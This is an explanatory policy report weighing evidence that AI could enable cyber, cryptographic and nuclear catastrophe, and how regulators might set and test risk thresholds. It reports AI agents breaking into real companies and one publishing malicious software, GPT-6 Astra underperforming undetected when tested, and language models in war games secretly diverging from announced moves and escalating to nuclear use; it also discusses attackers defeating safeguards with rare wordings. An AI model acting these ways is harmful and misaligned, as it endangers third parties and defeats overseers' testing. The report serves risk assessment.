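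These cases show that AI agents can break into real companies without a person guiding them. They are weak evidence of how often agents would do so in ordinary use, because in each case somebody had told the model to hack something and had removed safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The agents also stuck to the narrow task of passing a test, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals of their own. But all of these intrusions happened during testing, so a requirement that applied only to public release would not cover them.

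### What simulated attacks measure

Controlled tests show more clearly how fast AI's hacking skill is growing. The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to see whether a model can take them over unaided. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that together would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Simulated network | Model | Results published | Complete takeovers |
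|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level exercises in individual skills, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. It instead set up an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

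Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence against the most alarming prediction, that disaster would come soon after such a model reached the public. It is weaker evidence about the long run, since GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

The AI Security Institute also estimates the length of the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both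 trends. By then the measure was becoming unreliable, because the longest task in the set takes an expert only 12 hours and the new models almost always finished the long tasks.

Zero Energy was meant to be much harder than The Last Ones. It has stronger security, and the AI Security Institute did not plant a way in. Yet *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over the network in every run they completed. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a set-up error had given the model a head start. The pace surprised the institute, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging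 organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

No security team was watching any of these networks, so the results don't simply carry over to guarded ones. An attacker who succeeds in three attempts out of ten, and can keep trying unnoticed, has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If each failed attempt instead had a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 46%. The 50% figure is invented for illustration.

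Recent models have also barely improved at avoiding detection. Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Claude entered real systems, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from Sol's 85%, but 52% at evasion, up from 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI said in September that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first limited its most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

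### Weaknesses in shared cryptography

Cryptography mainly protects data through encryption, which keeps messages secret, and digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a payment or software update comes from the right sender. Both rely on mathematical problems assumed to be too hard for anyone to solve quickly. Because most of the internet uses the same few methods, a fast solution to one of these problems would affect many systems at once, just as the failure of a single product would affect all 1,000 hospitals that rely on it.

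AI has begun to make progress on such problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected any system in use.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies say that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also plan to move their own systems to the newer standards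 by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that the conflicting messages rattled markets. The two statements could both be true, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, which matters much more to an agency with decades of secrets than to an online shopper.

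CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) presents the companies' joint statement as a strong sign that a catastrophic failure of cryptography is not imminent. But the companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't judge how far the weaknesses are from a practical attack. The companies' urgency about replacing their own systems suggests they expect the danger to grow.

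Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is already replacing its older cryptographic methods, so early discoveries can show which replacements deserve trust. His optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard mathematical problems behind cryptography at once.

A safety guarantee for a model would do little about this kind of risk. The danger comes from knowing that a method is weak, and a rival laboratory in another country can work out the same mathematics. Organisations can remove the danger only by replacing the method before someone exploits the weakness.

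### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own code, they don't have to hide, and developers can give them new models first. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, through a programme for defensive work, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to search a copy of its research platform, and it found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

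Safeguards can hinder defenders, however. The models that carried out the July intrusion at Hugging Face had no safety filters. When the company used frontier models to help analyse the attack, those models' filters blocked some of the work, and the company turned to GLM, an open-weight model, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) recounts.

Defenders must also repair the flaws they find and get those repairs installed. Suppose a supplier takes ten days to repair a flaw, and its customers take another 60 to install the repair. If AI cuts the repair time to one day, the customers are still exposed for 61 days, down from 70. An attacker needs only one customer who hasn't installed the repair. Large technology companies can install repairs quickly, but a small hospital or water company may have old equipment and nobody to maintain it. Software that engineers have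 proved free of certain flaws would need fewer repairs.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure. Some of these companies sell the AI tools that defenders would buy. But NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had given a similar warning in June, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

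The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore most plausible for well-staffed organisations and over the long run. During the next few years, attackers may gain more against everyone else. Restricting access to the best models gives defenders only a short head start, because open-weight models are just months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

### What remains unshown

To turn a flaw into a catastrophe, an attacker would have to enter well-defended systems, stay hidden, reach something important, do damage that backups and spare parts can't quickly repair, and do it in many places before defenders react. There is strong public evidence that AI can find flaws and enter weakly defended networks, but much less that it can do the rest. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, suggests that AI could attack physical systems,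 but the simulated network had no defenders. There is no public case of AI causing lasting physical damage through a cyberattack.

Attackers have also had reasons to hold back. Governments with the skill to attack a power grid usually fear retaliation, and criminals usually want a ransom more than a blackout. AI could give similar skill to people who don't fear retaliation and aren't after money.

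An attacker can cause a catastrophe without intending to. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread far beyond. Something similar happened on a much smaller scale when Mythos 5 published its malicious software. The model had not selected the 15 systems that ran the software, and it stole from a security company it had not previously identified. The library's automatic defences removed the software after an hour. An official has good reason to expect more break-ins and to treat another NotPetya as a realistic possibility, but has much less evidence for an attack that disables physical infrastructure for months. The AI Security Institute said in May that it was adding active defences to its simulated networks. Results from those networks would be better evidence of the risk than another takeover of an undefended network.

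## Judging the evidence that AI could enable a nuclear catastrophe

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed that it does. AI could make a nuclear catastrophe more likely by helping someone else build a weapon, or by giving a government bad information or advice while it decides whether to launch. It could also help an attacker interfere with the systems that detect missiles and transmit orders, or help a country find the forces that a rival keeps hidden in order to retaliate if attacked.

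A private user of a chat model could try to build a nuclear weapon, but the other dangers depend mainly on states, which own the arsenals, satellites and command networks and decide how much AI to connect to them. A law restricting what AI developers may deploy therefore affects nuclear risk less directly than biological or cyber risk.

### Help with building a weapon

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chat model can't supply. Producing either takes specialised industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Governments guard their military stocks, and international inspectors monitor civilian material in most countries.

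Knowing how to design a nuclear weapon has long been a weaker barrier than obtaining the material for one. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a terrorist group has a 20% chance of working out a design and a one in 100,000 chance of obtaining enough material. An AI that made the design certain would increase the group's chance of doing both fivefold, but only from one in 500,000 to one in 100,000. AI might be more useful to a government that already has plants to produce the material, though such a government usually has its own specialists too.

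Outsiders can't measure how much current models would help, because the most relevant tests are secret. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes government testing of Claude and reports that President Biden had just called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. No one has published a nuclear equivalent of the laboratory trial in which beginners attempted biology tasks with and without AI.

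In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for America's nuclear weapons. The program sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs and checked how the classifier labeled test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. The company already uses the classifier on real Claude conversations and says that early data suggest it works well.

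A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, missing a dangerous conversation and flagging a harmless one. The test was also small, with just over 300 prompts, all artificial to protect users' privacy. Even a perfect score on 300 harmless prompts would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%, enough to flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The classifier also covers only Anthropic's own service, so it can't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model, though control of fissile material still works in that case.

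### AI between the sensors and the leader

A government that detects what looks like a missile attack may have only minutes to respond. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process, verify and present the information. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces said that AI had become integral to the command's mission because it helps analyse vast streams of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026).

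Some of these uses could make nuclear forces safer. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) finds opportunities in planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, provided people keep control of critical decisions. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) revisits the pair's earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

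The worry is that AI could mislead leaders who formally remain in charge. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns in its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that faster warfare leaves less time for judgement, and that a commander under pressure may receive a list of options that omits the creative ones. He also points to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own.

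A false alarm in 1983 shows what human judgement can contribute. On 26 September, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

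Petrov relied on the fact that a real attack was very unlikely to begin with. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and that a warning system catches every attack but raises one false alarm every 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is only about 1%. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, that chance would rise to about 9%, so an officer who believed every alarm would still be wrong ten times out of eleven. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, even the original alarm would be right about 91% of the time. An officer therefore has to know the political situation as well as what the sensors report.

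AI could supply some of that context, but it could also leave the officer with no way to check the alarm if the software had already merged the satellite, radar and intelligence reports into one confident assessment. Petrov had separate sources to compare and his own idea of what an attack would look like. He also admitted that he had not been certain, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on, so merely having a person in his position would not have been enough.

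### War games with AI leaders

Researchers can't experiment on real nuclear decisions, so they have asked language models to play national leaders. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, including one that began without a conflict. All five models, which are now obsolete, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and on rare occasions a country used nuclear weapons. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to behave safely.

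Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 led rival nuclear powers through 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more extreme one and notified only the side whose choice it had changed.

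Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows how many of those sides reached each level of escalation.

| Level reached, out of 14 sides | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts, posturing or demonstrations, or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack, or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
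| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above actual battlefield use, so the second row may include sides that made that threat without firing anything. Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, but the model had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

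No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and never beat another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75% of its games against the other models. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

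A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests have to vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

### What a simulated leader can show

These games are much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would end. The models have no families or cities to lose, and a game with a fixed last turn has no aftermath, so a player facing defeat has little to lose by taking extreme risks. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression was role-play. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a model would choose nuclear war, and newer models may behave differently.

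The largest gap is that no human takes part. A government is far more likely to use a model as an adviser than to put it in command, and the danger then depends on whether leaders follow its advice. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. This is better evidence that a model's advice could be bad, but it still doesn't show that an experienced leader would follow it.

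Users may also be able to make the advice less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an existing war game and substantially reduced escalation. This result undermines the claim that language models are inherently prone to escalation. It also confirms how much their advice depends on the set-up, and nobody can test every set-up that a real crisis might produce.

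### Interference with warning and command systems

An intruder in a nuclear command network could create a false alarm, hide a real attack or cut a government off from its forces. Merely discovering the intruder might convince that government that an attack was about to begin. If an AI model interprets the sensor data, an attacker could also target that model by feeding it misleading data. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that AI in nuclear systems introduces new vulnerabilities that could make inadvertent escalation more likely.

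Public evidence that AI could enable a nuclear catastrophe is mostly indirect. AI models have taken over simulated company networks, but those had no active defenders, whereas governments isolate and guard their nuclear networks and keep the details secret. The harm an intrusion could do also depends on how a state plans to respond to a warning of attack. A government has little time to discover that a warning is false if it plans to launch before enemy warheads land, but it can wait if it is able to absorb an attack and still retaliate.

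The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its safeguards with AI in mind. Such reviews could find weaknesses that no test of a commercial model would reveal, but governments would probably keep most of the results secret.

### Finding hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. A country is unlikely to attack first if some of its enemy's weapons will survive, which is why several nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. AI could make these weapons harder to hide by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can.

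Small improvements in detection could have a large effect. Suppose a country has ten mobile launchers and its enemy has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The enemy's chance of finding all ten is about one in 1,000. If the chance of finding each launcher rises to 90%, the chance of finding all ten is 35%, and if it rises to 99%, the chance of finding all ten is 90%. The enemy would also have to destroy the launchers before they moved. But the hiding country can't see how well its enemy's AI works, and fear alone might lead it to put its weapons on higher alert or give local commanders more authority to fire.

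There is little public evidence that AI can do this reliably. Kimball quotes a US government commission that predicted in 2021 that AI would make finding and hitting military targets "faster and more efficient", but that was a forecast about targets in general. He also worries about AI-guided attacks on sites connected with nuclear weapons, and cites India's 2025 attack on Pakistan as an example. The attack shows that nuclear powers will take this kind of risk, but Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such a strike need not lead to nuclear war.

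### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. In May 2026 the Trump administration went further and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing those decisions as well as executing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control in some form.

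Governments have been less willing to accept rules from outside. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first on AI in nuclear command systems. In the resolution, which is not legally binding, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained.

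Nuclear diplomacy made little progress in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February, and a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, but that all nine boycotted the meeting.

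Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. It expects the risks to come more from how military organisations use AI than from the abilities of any single model. Governments' promises are weakest on this use of AI, because they have not agreed what "human control" means or how anyone would check it. An officer who has seen only an AI's summary could satisfy most of the published wording. Even a formal rule requiring human authorisation would not ensure that the human had accurate information.

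The evidence on nuclear catastrophe is weaker than the evidence on biological or cyber catastrophe. The biological evidence includes a randomised laboratory trial with human participants, although the models it tested are out of date. The cyber evidence includes repeated tests of current models and break-ins at real companies. The nuclear evidence consists of secret tests, games without human players, and expert reasoning supported by a few historical near-disasters. An official can't turn this into a probability, but shouldn't treat the lack of measurements as a sign of safety, because a nuclear war could kill more people than almost any cyberattack. However, requiring AI developers to prove their models safe would do little about the most serious nuclear dangers, which depend on how governments build their warning systems and how quickly they plan to fire.

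## Setting an acceptable level of risk and asking whether tests can show it is met

After weighing the evidence on biological, cyber and nuclear catastrophe, officials must still decide how much risk to allow. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which the law forbids deployment. It combines a probability with a severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have used such numbers for decades, though mostly to guide their judgement rather than as strict limits.

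### How other industries chose their numbers

The best-known risk limit comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each catastrophic failure condition to have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Such a failure would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total,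 or one in a billion per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed under its rules have proved acceptably safe in service. It does not regard the figure as a target for accident rates, and a manufacturer can't comply by calculation alone. The manufacturer must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure.

The usual limit for nuclear power is that accidents should damage a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years of operation. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, presents this as a limit that reactor designs must be shown to meet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats it less strictly. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commissioners in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging regulations and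 told their staff that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC's main goals limit the risk to people. For example, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living within a mile of a plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.

The NRC's advisory committee proposed a trial set of these goals in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and the commissioners tried out a revised version for two years before adopting a final one in 1986. The commissioners also wanted the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material to stay below one in a million per reactor-year. In 1993 the staff gave up trying to define a large release, after finding that any definition would make this goal far stricter than the health goals it was meant to serve.

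Chemical regulators have dealt most directly with accidents that kill many people at once. They use a curve that shows, for each number of deaths *N*, how often an accident may kill *N* people or more. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets one point on such a curve: a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is greater than 1 in 5,000 per year. The HSE based this limit on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

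Limits on individual risk can't replace the curve. The HSE regards a one-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable for any one person. An activity with a one-in-a-million annual chance of killing everyone on Earth would meet that standard.

The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death criterion to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Extrapolated to 100,000 deaths, this rule would allow one such accident in ten million years. The experts who forecast epidemics estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that deadly, which is 30,000 times higher. The comparison is rough because the HSE meant its criterion for single industrial sites, while the experts were estimating the risk from all human causes worldwide. Still, a limit for AI based on the same rule would be far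 below any risk that forecasters can estimate with confidence.

### Who would choose a number for AI

AI companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, but they rarely say how much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by what a model can do instead of by the probability of harm, and companies have increasingly done so.

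Dalrymple and colleagues would go further than regulators by having the safety specification contain limits that society has chosen, ideally through collective deliberation, such as a curve of how often harms of each size may occur. People would have to settle questions that engineers cannot settle for them, including how to weigh benefits against deaths, how much to spend on reducing risk, and how cautious to be when estimates are poor. Deliberation within one country might not be enough. The British ministers who accepted the risk at Canvey Island answered to the people who lived there, but an epidemic would kill people in countries that had no say.

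*Affirmative safety* suggests, as examples for discussion, a limit of one in 100,000 on the chance of each of three outcomes: AI-enabled biological weapons that threaten global security, major cyber threats to national security, and AI systems escaping human control. It allows a one in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. But it doesn't say what period these limits cover, so the yearly risk could grow with the number of models released. If developers released 20 models a year and each carried the maximum risk in the first three categories, the total would be about one in 1,700 per year. The Concorde officials avoided this problem by setting a total limit first and then dividing it up.

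Someone would also have to estimate the risk to compare it with the limit. In 2025, Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build one, as physicists had calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists could work from the measured properties of nuclear reactions, but no comparable theory predicts when people will lose control of an AI system. A company's estimate would therefore mostly reflect its own judgement, and the company would have an interest in keeping the estimate low.

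Koessler and colleagues recognise this danger. One of their remedies is to give each step of a possible attack to a different assessor, so that nobody estimates the whole risk. They consider current risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a release decision, so they recommend that a company choose a tolerable risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it without further safeguards, and then test for those capabilities. Choosing the limit in advance makes it harder to call a risk acceptable after the fact. It also lets a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard. However, if the company's estimate of the risk from a capability is wrong by a factor of 100, it will set the capability threshold in the wrong place, and no test of the model will reveal the mistake.

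### What a clean test record can prove

A more direct approach is to use the model many times and count the failures. Suppose each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a tester sees no failures in *n* uses, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

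| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | Failures at this rate with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 a day |
| 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 1 every 2.7 years |

These figures assume that no trial fails. If one does, a tester would need about 4.7 billion trials in total, with no second failure, to show a failure rate below one in a billion.

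A clean test record is easy to overinterpret. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that it fails less than three times per million miles. A car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of passing this test. Regulators don't always ask for confidence levels. The NRC's staff (1997) acknowledged that, in practice, they had not used them when applying the safety goals.

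As the table shows, a failure rate of one in a billion would still allow about one failure a day on a service with a billion daily uses. Most of these failures would do no harm, because a dangerous answer leads to catastrophe only if it reaches someone with the will and the means to use it. If one failure in a million led to catastrophe (an invented figure), 365 failures a year would cause one about every 2,700 years. The line drawn from the HSE's criterion would allow a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people only once in ten million years.

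Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the original case against relying on tests to show such low failure rates. The two NASA researchers considered software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If the software just meets this limit, testing one copy would take more than a million years, on average, to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

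They also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For one program, finding the last fault they needed to remove would alone have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

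Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system received only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of the million years. Chat models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run many copies at once. A service with a billion daily uses would reach three billion trials in three days.

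Judging the answers is harder. At one minute per answer, checking three billion would take 25,000 people a full year. Another AI could check them, but the test would then be only as reliable as that AI. If it overlooked one kind of dangerous answer, the test would record no failures of that kind, however often the model gave such answers.

### Why a clean record means less for AI

The 3/*n* formula works only if the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use, but attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one strange wording in a billion makes a model give dangerous help. Ordinary users would almost never type it, and three billion random tests might include it only a few times. But an attacker who finds it can publish it for others and use it every time, so the model's failure rate for that attacker is 100%.

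Attackers can also automate their search. If a random attack succeeds once in a million attempts, someone who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers hire people to attack their models before release, and this finds far more weaknesses than random sampling does. But it can't show how often a model will fail under future attacks because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a later attacker may be more skilled.

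The way people use a system also changes after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might behave more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so an old safety record would no longer apply. A general AI model faces much larger changes, since people keep finding new uses for it and connecting it to new tools. Developers also update the model, and in principle each update creates a new system that needs its own three billion trials, unless the developer can show that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour.

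A model may also recognise a test, and GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, three billion clean trials show only how it behaves in tests, and more trials would not help. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by replaying requests from real users. They would then need to show that the model can't tell the tests from real use, which is hard when the model may be hiding what it knows.

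Instead of using artificial tests, a developer could release the model to a small group and count failures in real use. This is a sensible way to measure frequent, minor failures, but not the risk of an epidemic, because the first recorded failure could be the epidemic.

### Layers of protection and the assumption of independence

Aircraft engineers measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often the whole system will, so they don't have to fly a design for three billion hours before certifying it. One tool for this is a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. If the disaster requires several independent failures at once, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest applying the same method to AI, for instance by having several models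 look for malicious requests.

Suppose a chat model has three safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks each request, and another filter that checks each answer. Each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three miss the same request once in a billion. Testers can check each safeguard's miss rate with about 3,000 trials without a miss, so 9,000 trials seem to be enough, where testing all three safeguards together would take three billion.

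Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures share a cause, such as a request in an obscure code that none of the three can read. This cause defeats all three once in 100,000 requests. The combined failure rate is therefore about 10,000 times higher than calculated, even though each safeguard performs as well in its own test as before.

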